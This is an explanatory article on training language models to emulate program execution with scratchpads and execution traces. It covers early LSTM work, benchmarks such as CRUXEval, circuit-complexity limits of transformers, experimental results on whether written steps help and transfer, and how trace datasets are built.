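# Training language models to emulate program execution, and whether it teaches them to reason

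## What it means to train a model to run a program

A language model is a neural network that predicts the words that follow a given text. Because programs are also text, researchers can train a language model to predict what a program will do when it runs and to write out the steps the program takes. The model then does the work of an interpreter, the software that normally runs code. The idea dates back to at least 2014. Its advocates expect a model that writes out the steps to predict a program's result correctly more often than one that gives the result immediately. They also expect practice at following programs to make the model better at other tasks, such as writing code, solving math problems and reasoning about everyday matters.

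### Programs, states and traces

A program is a list of instructions in a formal language such as Python. It takes data as input and returns a result as output. An interpreter carries out the instructions one at a time, following the rules of the language exactly. Most instructions change the value of a variable, which is a name for a stored piece of data, such as a number or some text.

A short example comes from Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, the paper that introduced scratchpads for language models. It is a function, meaning a named piece of program that takes an input and returns an output. With plainer variable names than the original v0 and v4, it reads:

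```
def f(number):
    number += 0
    rounds = 2
    while rounds > 0:
        rounds -= 1
        number *= 2
    return number
```

The first line names the function and its input. The second adds zero to the input, which changes nothing, and the third sets a counter to 2. The "while" line starts a loop, and the interpreter repeats the two lines beneath it as long as the counter is above zero. The first of these lowers the counter by one, and the second doubles the number. The last line returns the result. For the input 6, the function doubles the number twice and returns 24.

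The program state is the values of all variables and the line reached at one moment of the run. Just after the first doubling, for instance, the number is 12 and the counter is 1. An execution trace is the ordered record of the lines executed and the program state after each. A trace can be much longer than its program because a line inside a loop appears again on every pass. The function above has six lines in its body and takes ten steps to finish, but it would take 304 steps if the counter started at 100.

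A model emulates a program when it predicts the program's run without using an interpreter. Researchers use an interpreter beforehand to produce the traces for training and the correct answers for marking. An interpreter is also faster than a language model at running a program that doubles 6 twice, and it makes no errors. Researchers study emulation because the training might improve the model's other abilities, and because a model might be able to emulate code that no interpreter can run, such as code with missing parts.

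### How a language model learns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor for each token, which Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, a survey of models for code, write in essentially this form:

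P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. The same procedure applies to execution traces once a tool has converted them to text.

Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied collection of text. Mid-training comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages. Mid-training data are typically more specialised, with a lot of code and mathematics but still some general text, and the phase is shorter than pretraining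 but longer than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a narrower set of examples, to fit the model to a particular job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) produced the code-writing model Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on public Python files.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating text. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the grader can be a program that runs the attempt and checks the result.

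A model can go through all of these stages. *CWM* (2025), a report from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes a 32-billion-parameter model of the same name that was pretrained, mid-trained on Python execution traces and records of software agents at work, fine-tuned, and then trained with reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and software engineering tasks. Research groups differ in the stage at which they introduce traces.

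### The task in symbols

Let π be the source text of a program, x its input and y the output an interpreter returns. The training data consist of many triples (π, x, y). In direct prediction, the model receives π and x and must output y without writing intermediate steps.

The alternative adds the program states s₁, s₂, …, s_T, where T is the number of lines executed and each state is the one that holds after the corresponding line. The model receives π and x as before, but now it must write all T states in order and only then y. The text in which it writes the states is a scratchpad. Written as probabilities, the two tasks are:

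Direct prediction: P(y | π, x)

Scratchpad: P(s₁ | π, x) × P(s₂ | π, x, s₁) × … × P(y | π, x, s₁, …, s_T)

In the first line, the model must predict the effect of the whole run at once. In the second, each factor covers the effect of a single line of code, given everything written so far. Each problem is much smaller, but there are T + 1 of them, and a mistake in an early state can make every later state wrong.

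For the doubling function with the input 6, the two training targets look like this:

| Line executed | Scratchpad target | Direct-prediction target |
|---|---|---|
| `number += 0` | number = 6 | |
| `rounds = 2` | number = 6, rounds = 2 | |
| `while rounds > 0` | number = 6, rounds = 2 | |
| `rounds -= 1` | number = 6, rounds = 1 | |
| `number *= 2` | number = 12, rounds = 1 | |
| `while rounds > 0` | number = 12, rounds = 1 | |
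| `rounds -= 1` | number = 12, rounds = 0 | |
| `number *= 2` | number = 24, rounds = 0 | |
| `while rounds > 0` | number = 24, rounds = 0 | |
| `return number` | output = 24 | 24 |

In the format of Nye and colleagues, the model also writes each executed line, since working out which line comes next is part of the task. On the third visit to the "while" line, for example, the counter has reached zero, so the next line is the "return" and not another subtraction. A model that gets this wrong will run the loop once more and arrive at 48, even if its arithmetic is correct.

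Outcome accuracy is the share of runs in which the model gives the right final output. Process accuracy is the share in which every intermediate state is also right, so an examiner can measure it only when the model writes those states out, not when it predicts the output directly. A model that writes 13 after the first doubling and still ends with 24 has the outcome right but the process wrong.

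A code world model is trained to predict a single step of execution. Maharaj and colleagues give the general formula as s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a), meaning that the model predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and an action a. For a running program, the action is the line executed, so the model fills in one row of the table from the row above it. Meta's CWM is a code world model that produces a full trace by repeating this step.

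### Two separate claims

The first claim is that models predict a program's execution better when they write out its states. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, found that their largest models could write working solutions to 59.6% of a set of basic programming problems, but generally could not predict what a given program would output for a given input, even after fine-tuning on that task. To address this, Nye and several of the same researchers tried scratchpads and got better results. The claim is fairly easy to test by training the same starting model on the same programs, once with the states and once without, and comparing outcome accuracy.

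The second claim is that this training transfers, meaning that it improves performance on tasks other than the one trained on. Meta's team states this as a premise in *CWM*: a model that learns only what code looks like is missing something, and learning what code does should help it write, test and debug programs. Others hope the training will also help with mathematics and with reasoning in ordinary language, where there is no program to follow.

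Transfer is harder to establish, because a model trained on traces has also trained for longer, and on more code-like text, than it had before. A fair test therefore needs a comparison model with the same amount of extra training on something else. Success at predicting traces doesn't establish transfer either. A trace is a rigid kind of text, and a model predicts it token by token like any other text, so it may become very good at traces and at nothing else. Austin and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. Their models wrote programs tolerably well but could hardly run them, so one skill does not automatically bring the other.

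### Learning to Execute

Research on the task is older than today's language models. *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) trained a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, to read short programs and print their results. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each symbol to the next. This one had two layers of 400 cells each and about 2.5 million parameters. It had no scratchpad, so it predicted every result directly.

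A generator built the programs at random from addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable assignments, if-statements and loops, and each program ended by printing one integer. The programs took no external input, so in the notation above there is a π and a y but no x. One program sets a variable to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. Two settings controlled the difficulty: "length", the number of digits in the integers, and "nesting", the number of times the generator could combine operations.

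Because the network read each program only once, from left to right, Zaremba and Sutskever used only programs that can be evaluated in a single pass with limited memory. They allowed no nested loops, and they capped the number of repetitions in a loop and one of the two factors in every multiplication at four times the length setting. In the examples they print, each loop adds or subtracts the same amount a few times, which amounts to a small multiplication. This is a long way from running arbitrary code. Still, the network began with no knowledge of what any character meant and had to learn from examples alone that "+" stands for addition and that 7 follows 6. Consistently replacing each character with a different one would have made the task no harder for the network.

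Training on the hardest programs from the start worked poorly, so the researchers tried curriculum learning, which follows a plan for how difficult the examples should be. The plan they call naive starts with one-digit numbers and no nesting, and raises the difficulty whenever progress stalls. It sometimes did worse than no curriculum. A mixed plan picks the difficulty of each example at random, from the easiest level up to the target. The combined plan takes some examples from the naive plan and some from the mixed one. On program evaluation, it beat training without a curriculum in every setting they tried.

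Zaremba and Sutskever hypothesize that the explanation lies in how the network uses its memory, though they did not examine that memory to confirm it. To add two five-digit numbers, the network must store at least five digits before it can print anything. If it has been trained on nothing longer, it may spread those digits over all of its memory, because nothing in its training favors leaving part of it free. It would then have to rearrange everything to handle six-digit numbers. Including some hard examples from the beginning would prevent this.

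The best-known result comes from a side experiment on plain addition, included because readers can judge its difficulty more easily. With the combined curriculum, the network added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. That figure overstates the network's ability for two reasons. It is the share of correct characters, not correct answers. The network also received the correct earlier digits when it predicted each new one, even if it had predicted them wrongly, a practice known as teacher forcing.

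One of their loop programs shows both effects. It starts from 1079, adds 4729 ten times and should print 48369. The network trained with the combined curriculum predicted 48009. Three of the five digits are right, so the answer counts as mostly correct even though the number is wrong. After the network predicted 0 for the third digit, the test supplied the correct 3 before it predicted the fourth. Without that correction, the network would have had to continue from its own mistake, and Zaremba and Sutskever say that accuracy would almost surely be lower in that case.

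Per-character accuracy can look respectable even when nearly every answer is wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got each digit right 99% of the time would get about 90% of ten-digit sums entirely right, but at 80% per digit it would get only about 11%.

They also acknowledged that the network might have learned shortcuts instead of addition. It could get many digits right by adding each column and ignoring the carry, or by memorising the sums of all two-digit numbers and combining them to get longer sums. Testing on very different programs would expose such shortcuts, but their training and test programs came from the same distribution. Later researchers have tested for shortcuts using runs longer than any the model saw in training. Staying correct on these longer runs is called length generalisation.

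### The benchmarks

Researchers still give models the 2014 task, now with harder programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests whether models can predict, without tools, the output of much larger programs and part of the program state at two fixed points during execution. But most of the evidence on the two claims comes from a handful of older benchmarks.

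*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of execution prediction. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and the matching output. In CRUXEval-O, the model gets the function and the input and must give the output. In CRUXEval-I, it gets the function and the output and must find an input that produces it; any input that works counts as correct. One of the functions strips every "a" from the end of a text, then every "e". Given "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 answered "xxxx", but the correct output is "xxxxaa" because the text does not end in "a" when the first step runs.

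MBPP and HumanEval test whether a model can write short programs. Austin and colleagues' MBPP has 974 Python tasks for entry-level programmers, each with a written description and three test cases. Chen and colleagues' HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems in which the model must complete a function from its description, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Researchers often report scores as pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes.

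SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as a set of 500 problems, taken from real Python projects, that professional developers screened for fairness. The model receives a project's code and a user's bug report, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

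GSM8K, a common benchmark for reasoning outside code, comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It contains about 8,500 school math problems in everyday language that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

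## Why writing out intermediate states helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that do a fixed amount of computation for each token they write. A program, however, can run for ten steps or ten million. Nye and colleagues suggested that this mismatch at least partly explains why models could write programs but not predict their output. With a scratchpad, the model can do more computation for longer runs by writing more tokens.

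### What a written state adds

A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text so far. It does this with attention, which gathers information from the hidden states of earlier tokens in the layer below. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

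A longer prompt gives the network more tokens to process at each layer, but no more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) points out that information can pass through at most L successive steps during one forward pass of a network with L layers. Suppose a model has 40 layers and a program executes 300 lines, each using the result of the one before. The model needs a shortcut to predict the output directly. The doubling function has one, since doubling a number 100 times is the same as multiplying it by 2^100. Many programs have no shortcut, or none that a model finds.

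Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. A result from the last layer is then available at the first layer, and the model can use all of its layers to process it further. A model that writes T tokens makes T passes in sequence.

The scratchpad also serves as memory. It keeps intermediate values in the text, where attention can retrieve them, so the network doesn't have to carry them all in its hidden states. To execute `total = total + price` late in a long run, the model needs only the latest written values of the two variables.

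Writing out each intermediate result also rounds it to a definite symbol. Hidden states are made of continuous numbers, so small inaccuracies can build up when each step feeds into the next. A token is chosen from a fixed vocabulary, so if the model gives "12" a probability of 90% and writes it, the next step starts from exactly 12. Nye and colleagues expected this to stop small errors from compounding. But if the model writes the wrong token, the next step starts from the wrong value. If errors were independent, a model that got 99.9% of steps right would complete a 304-step trace without a mistake about 74% of the time, and one that got 99% right would do so about 5% of the time.

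Finally, a trace gives the model more to learn from because it supplies a correct target after every line. When a model trained on direct prediction answers 48 instead of 24, the training example shows that the answer is incorrect but not which line the model got wrong.

Computation, memory and rounding all help while the model is producing an answer. The richer training signal helps only during training, so researchers can isolate its effect by training a model on written-out intermediate states and then making it answer without them.

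### Programs that need many steps

Researchers make the argument about depth precise with circuit complexity, the study of how many logic gates a problem requires and how they must be arranged. A gate takes in zeros and ones and outputs a zero or a one. An AND gate outputs a one only if all its inputs are ones, and a majority gate outputs a one if more than half are. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

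Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what is known about what transformers can compute. The key class is TC⁰, which contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. A transformer's forward pass also has constant depth, because the number of layers does not depend on the input. Several groups have proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies within TC⁰, provided that its numerical precision grows at most logarithmically with input length. The proofs replace each part of each layer with a small group of gates, using majority gates to compute the averages in attention.

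TC⁰ is not trivial. A program that adds a thousand numbers to a total looks sequential, but the order of the additions doesn't matter, and a shallow circuit can combine them all at once. Order matters more in a program like this one, which has five variables and swaps two of them on each line:

```
a, b = b, a
c, e = e, c
b, c = c, b
d, a = a, d
```

Finding where the value that started in `a` ends up requires following the swaps. Each line is a permutation (a rearrangement) of five objects, and the whole program is a composition of these permutations. Combining neighbouring lines in pairs is faster than going line by line. Lines 1 and 2 together amount to one permutation, and so do lines 3 and 4. Pairing up the results in the same way, round after round, reduces 1,024 lines to a single permutation in ten rounds. A program of a million lines needs twenty, so the number of rounds still grows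 with the length of the program.

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve this way, with two-input gates and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete, meaning that it is in NC¹ and a simple translation turns any other problem in the class into it. A constant-depth method for the five-variable program would therefore give a constant-depth method for everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but nobody had proved it as of the latest work covered here. With four or fewer variables, the problem breaks down into steps that amount to counting, and it is in TC⁰.

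*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) applies this to ordinary code by sorting the ways a program can change its variables. From easiest to hardest, they are setting a value once and never changing it, overwriting a variable with a new value, updating it from its own old value as in `x = x + 5`, and copying or swapping values between variables. For variables with a limited range of values, the paper proves that an idealised transformer can track the first three in a single pass, over runs of any length. It cannot do the same for unrestricted swapping if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The theory therefore gives a reason to use a scratchpad only for long programs whose steps depend on one another in ways that no known shallow method can handle.

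### How far the steps reach

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens. "Chain of thought" is the common name for such tokens, whether they are program states or ordinary sentences. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens, and TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right, their result includes:

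TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The left half means that a transformer can imitate t(n) steps of a computer by writing t(n) tokens. The right half limits the gain, because a computer can imitate the transformer in roughly t(n)² steps.

A scratchpad adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because the model is then still within TC⁰, according to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta. If the scratchpad grows in proportion to the input length, the model can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The five-variable program is such a machine, since five objects have only 120 possible arrangements. The model writes down the arrangement after each line, and each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the current swap.

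If t(n) is a polynomial, such as n² or n³, then t(n)² + n² is a polynomial too. When we take all polynomials together, both ends of the formula become P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Transformers that write polynomially many tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof that a transformer can imitate a computer by writing tokens, the tokens closely resemble a program trace. The computer in the proof is a Turing machine, which has a long tape of symbols and a head that reads, writes and moves one cell at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, so the transformer never writes out the whole tape. When it needs the symbol under the head, it adds up the past movements to find the head's position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and reads off what the head wrote then. A model can look up a variable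 in a trace the same way, by finding the last line that assigned a value to it.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes T(n) tokens can simulate any circuit with T(n) gates. Writing these tokens helps more with deeper circuits, because the transformer can compute the gates one at a time instead of fitting the whole circuit into its layers.

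These theorems describe what transformers could do with ideal parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal's lower bound also assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the layers normalise their inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that removes part of this idealisation. It shows that transformers with the usual softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens they write. The amount of computation remains a problem. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is already a million, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that polynomially many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

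### What rests on conjecture

Only parts of the argument that transformers cannot run programs without writing down the steps have been proved. Other parts depend on open questions, although people often cite these results as proof.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| One forward pass stays within TC⁰ | Proved, for a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision |
| Composing permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete | Proved |
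| One pass cannot compose five-object permutations of every length | True if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Polynomially many written steps reach exactly P | Proved, for an idealised transformer |
| Polynomially many written steps solve problems that one pass cannot | True at logarithmic precision if TC⁰ ≠ P; proved at constant precision |

The last row has two answers because the result depends on the network's numerical precision. If the network uses the same number of digits however long the input is, one pass falls within AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰, so at constant precision the advantage of writing steps doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

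AI systems settled several old questions about computation in the autumn of 2026, so any claim that rests on a conjecture needs rechecking. Three 2026 posts on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity, discuss such results. *Open No More* lists a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, *The Exponential Time Refutation* covers the disproof of a conjecture about how long it takes to solve the logic problem 3-SAT, and *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* mentions proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. None of these results decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. The paper on the *Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, from November 2026, still assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, and in August Kolaitis and Sengupta described even the weaker question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open.

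If the two classes turned out to be equal, a fixed-depth solution to the five-variable program would exist in theory, but a model of ordinary size might not be able to hold it, and training might not find it.

### Learning the steps

Parameters that solve a task are of little use if training cannot find them. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2024) shows that even a linear next-token predictor, which is far simpler than a transformer, can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if the training data include suitable intermediate steps. On this account, much of the power of language models comes from predicting one token at a time from step-by-step data, and less from the particular network.

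Suppose that a task takes T steps, each simple enough to learn from examples. If the model fails at each step with probability at most ε/T, the chance of any failure in the whole sequence is at most ε. The model can therefore learn a complicated function by learning a simple one very accurately. The number of steps is then a measure of the difficulty, and Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a function requires its length complexity.

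The theorem requires someone to supply the correct steps. This is hard for most human reasoning, because nobody has a complete record of the steps, but for programs an interpreter produces one automatically. This is a strong theoretical reason to expect traces to be good training data for the skill they demonstrate, but it doesn't cover transfer to other tasks.

A model may need a scratchpad in practice even for problems that don't require one in theory. For example, He and colleagues trained small transformers to compose the operations of a group called A₄ × Z₅, a problem that a constant-depth circuit can solve. Without written steps, the models reached only 25% accuracy on sequences of 128 operations. They had learned the part of the problem that counting can solve and were guessing the rest.

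### The experiments of Nye and colleagues

The original scratchpad experiments came before most of this theory. Nye and colleagues used transformers with 2 million to 137 billion parameters, which Google had pretrained on web documents and dialogue. They tested arithmetic first and then programs, each time comparing a scratchpad with direct prediction.

"Show Your Work" (Nye et al., 2021) fine-tuned models of up to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums with numbers of one to eight digits. Some models were trained to write out the steps of long addition in a scratchpad, noting the carry at each digit, and others to give the answer directly. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved the task, while even the largest model without one failed. On sums with nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved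 steadily with size.

The next task was to evaluate polynomials of degree three or less, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad listed the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total. The direct models had to give the total immediately.

For programs, the scratchpad was an execution trace. The first programs, 400 for training and 200 for testing, were synthetic ones like the doubling function, with small integers, simple loops and if-statements. The next came from MBPP, whose human-written solutions use text, lists, dictionaries, library functions and recursion. The table gives the share of tasks with the right output. "Few-shot" means the model saw a few worked examples in its prompt and had no further training.

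| Task | Training | Direct prediction | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Few-shot | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python | Few-shot | 11% | 26.5% |
| Synthetic Python | Fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |
| MBPP | 374 MBPP tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| MBPP | MBPP plus sampled programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| MBPP | The same plus CodeNet | – | 25.2% |
| MBPP | The same plus CodeNet and single lines | – | 26.6% |

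The 26.5% score for few-shot prompting on synthetic programs depends on lenient marking. In the last line, the model kept writing the name of the function's variable instead of the word "output", and Nye and colleagues accepted this. Under strict marking, the score would have been close to zero. The fine-tuned results did not depend on this leniency.

On MBPP, the scratchpad model at first solved fewer tasks than the direct-prediction model, though it got slightly more individual outputs right (24.6% versus 22.0%). A task counted as solved only if the model got the outputs for all three of its inputs right. The training set had 374 tasks with three inputs each, or 1,122 examples at most.

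With more training data, the scratchpad model overtook the direct model. Nye and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter model write 80 candidate solutions to each training task, discarded those that crashed, and ran the rest to get new traces. This added about 17,000 programs. Many of them did not solve the task they were written for, but they were still useful for execution training because their traces correctly record what Python does. The scratchpad model's score rose from 5.1% to 17.3%, while the score of the direct model, trained on the same programs with only their outputs, fell from 10.3% to 5.1%.

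They next tried training scratchpad models on two more collections before this final stage. One was 670,904 traces of programs from CodeNet, a set of people's submissions to about 4,000 coding problems. The other was roughly 9 million examples of a single line of Python with the variables before and after it. Training on CodeNet alone raised the score to 25.2%, on the single lines alone to 23.4%, and on both to 26.6%.

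The fairest measure of the scratchpad's effect on MBPP is 17.3% against 5.1%, because both models learned from the same programs. The gap between 26.6% and 10.3% also reflects the extra data, which Nye and colleagues did not give to a direct model. The scores cover only 212 of the 500 test tasks, those whose correct traces fit within the 512 tokens the model could generate. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long runs, where the scratchpad should help most if the argument from computation is right.

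### Whether the written states do the work

A scratchpad model can write out intermediate steps when it answers, and it also gets more information in training because it learns from a correct target at every step. Nye and colleagues tried to separate these two advantages on long addition. They took models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and fine-tuned them to give the sum directly. If the gain had come from the extra information in training, these models should have done better than models trained only on direct answers, but they showed no significant benefit.

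This suggests that, for addition, the model has to write the steps down each time to benefit from them. Nye and colleagues did not repeat the test on programs, and the second round of fine-tuning may have erased something useful that the first had taught. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the claim that trace training transfers, because it suggests that practice with written steps may do little for answers given without them.

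In 2026, He and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test on permutations of five objects. They used the 60 permutations reachable by an even number of swaps, a group known as A₅, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that wrote the running result after every permutation composed sequences of up to 128 permutations with 100% accuracy. Other models were trained to predict the same running results at every position but never received their own results back as input, so they had the same training signal but no scratchpad.

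The models managed only short sequences. Accuracy collapsed at 16 permutations with two layers and at 64 with four, while a model with eight layers still got 88.6% right at 64. On long inputs, models with two, four and eight layers kept track of about the first 8, 30 and 110 permutations, so the limit nearly quadrupled each time the depth doubled. This fits the argument that the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can handle in one pass, even with a good training signal.

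He and colleagues also had the trained models write out their steps, then replaced those steps before the models answered. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9% when the replacement was filler, random tokens or a fixed template. They prove that this drop must occur in any transformer once sequences are long enough. The proof for A₅ assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the problem and the model might be able to answer without the written steps.

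The models also stayed at chance level when they wrote only every second or every k-th result. No theorem rules out skipping states for small k, since combining a few permutations takes a fixed amount of work. The models failed to learn it in training, which suggests that small steps are easier to learn as well as easier to compute.

The same researchers gave the A₅ problem in words to Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, got 62% right on sequences of four and 29% on sequences of eight when it used its full chain of thought. When filler replaced the chain of thought, no model exceeded 3%. But without a chain of thought, the models did just as badly on mathematical groups that a shallow circuit can handle. This part of the experiment therefore shows that the models depend on their written work, but not that the depth of the problem is the reason.

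### Wrong traces and right answers

All this suggests that the content of the written steps matters, but in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found a case in which it seems not to. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a path, the models wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken so far and the estimated distance to the goal. The trace lists each cell A* considers and each cell it has finished with, along with those two numbers. A checking program replayed the models' traces and marked as invalid any that broke the algorithm's rules.

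They then made a second training set in which every maze kept its correct path but received the trace of a different maze. The traces were still well formed, with plausible coordinates and costs, but were unrelated to the problem. Each training set contained 500,000 mazes. The table shows the share of test mazes for which the models found a valid path.

| Trained on | Tested on | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
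|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Mazes without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Caves made by a random walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Grids with random walls | Grids with random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Grids with random walls | Caves made by a random walk | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Training on traces of the wrong maze helped as much as training on correct ones, and often more. Models trained on the wrong traces never wrote a valid trace at test time, so they cannot have found the path by carrying out A* in their traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. As the share grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They concluded that a consistent format matters more than correct content. Fine-tuning an existing model, Qwen3 8B, gave largely similar results.

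This is strong evidence against the assumption that a trace must help because it describes the solution, but it does not refute the argument from depth. All the mazes were the same size, while the theorems concern inputs that keep growing, so a fixed network might well learn to solve these mazes without a valid search. The model also writes the path one move at a time and can read its earlier moves, so even the model with no trace had some written state to work from.

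He and colleagues do not discuss the maze experiments, but their account of filler tokens offers one possible explanation. Extra tokens with no useful content add no depth, but they give the network more positions where it can compute in parallel. That can help with problems that do not need many dependent steps. It would not help with composing long sequences of permutations, where they found that only the actual results worked.

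The maze models also learned a single algorithm, whereas a model that emulates programs has to follow different instructions each time. A trace from the wrong program would teach it nothing about what the lines of the given program do. Users often need the intermediate states themselves, for instance when a programmer wants to find where a value went wrong. In such cases, a correct output after an invalid trace is only a partial success.

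How often a correct path comes with a valid trace depends on the training. For the model trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, 97.7% of correct paths had a valid trace. In a separate test with smaller training sets and harder mazes than any in training, the figure dropped to 51.8%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths could also lower it. For the model trained on grids with random walls, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of these with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) criticises the wider assumption that correct intermediate tokens go together with correct answers.

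Nye and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for programs. Their scratchpad model trained only on MBPP gave the right output for 24.6% of inputs but a fully correct trace for only 6.7%, so most of its right outputs came with a mistake somewhere in the trace. Training with all the extra data raised these figures to 46.0% and 41.9%, so about nine in ten right outputs came with a fully correct trace.

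## Collecting programs, inputs and traces

Nye and colleagues' scratchpad model beat direct prediction on MBPP only after they had added about 17,000 programs to its training data. Later groups have used millions. In *Code execution for Code World Model training*, a talk on Meta's model, McMilin (2026) says that the supply of written code is finite, but running it can produce a nearly infinite supply of data. Most of the work is getting code to run and discarding runs that would mislead a model. There are six steps: choose programs, make them runnable, supply inputs, record the runs, discard the bad ones and remove any overlap with the test sets.

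### Choosing programs

Published code, the obvious source of programs, uses real libraries and comes in many styles, but little of it runs as it stands. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* that most programs from GitHub depend on inputs, files or packages that are hard to obtain. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) started with more than 14 million C files, of which about 1 million were self-contained. A tool that explores a program's paths for all possible inputs at once produced about 34,000 usable traces from the self-contained files, or about one for every 400 original files.

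Liu and colleagues turned instead to CodeNet's contest submissions and used mutation, a technique from software testing, to generate more programs from them. Their tool makes 12 kinds of small changes to a program, such as replacing a constant, turning a multiplication into a division, swapping "break" and "continue", or running a loop backwards. Mutants that no longer solve the contest problem are still useful, like the failed solutions in the scratchpad experiments. After dropping mutants that would not run, they had about 2.8 million programs. They trained a 12-layer transformer, CodeExecutor, on these, on 3.4 million variants of examples from the official Python tutorial, and on 9 million single lines of code. Mutation produces many programs with little effort, but they closely resemble the originals. The tutorial variants all came from a few programs, and Liu and colleagues note that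 this limited the variants' diversity.

Researchers can also have a language model write programs of a chosen difficulty. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *ExecVerify* that existing training sets were badly matched in difficulty to the models trained on them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, solved about 70% of a sample from SemCoder on the first attempt, while even much stronger models could not solve 52.1% of the problems in a sample from CodeI/O.

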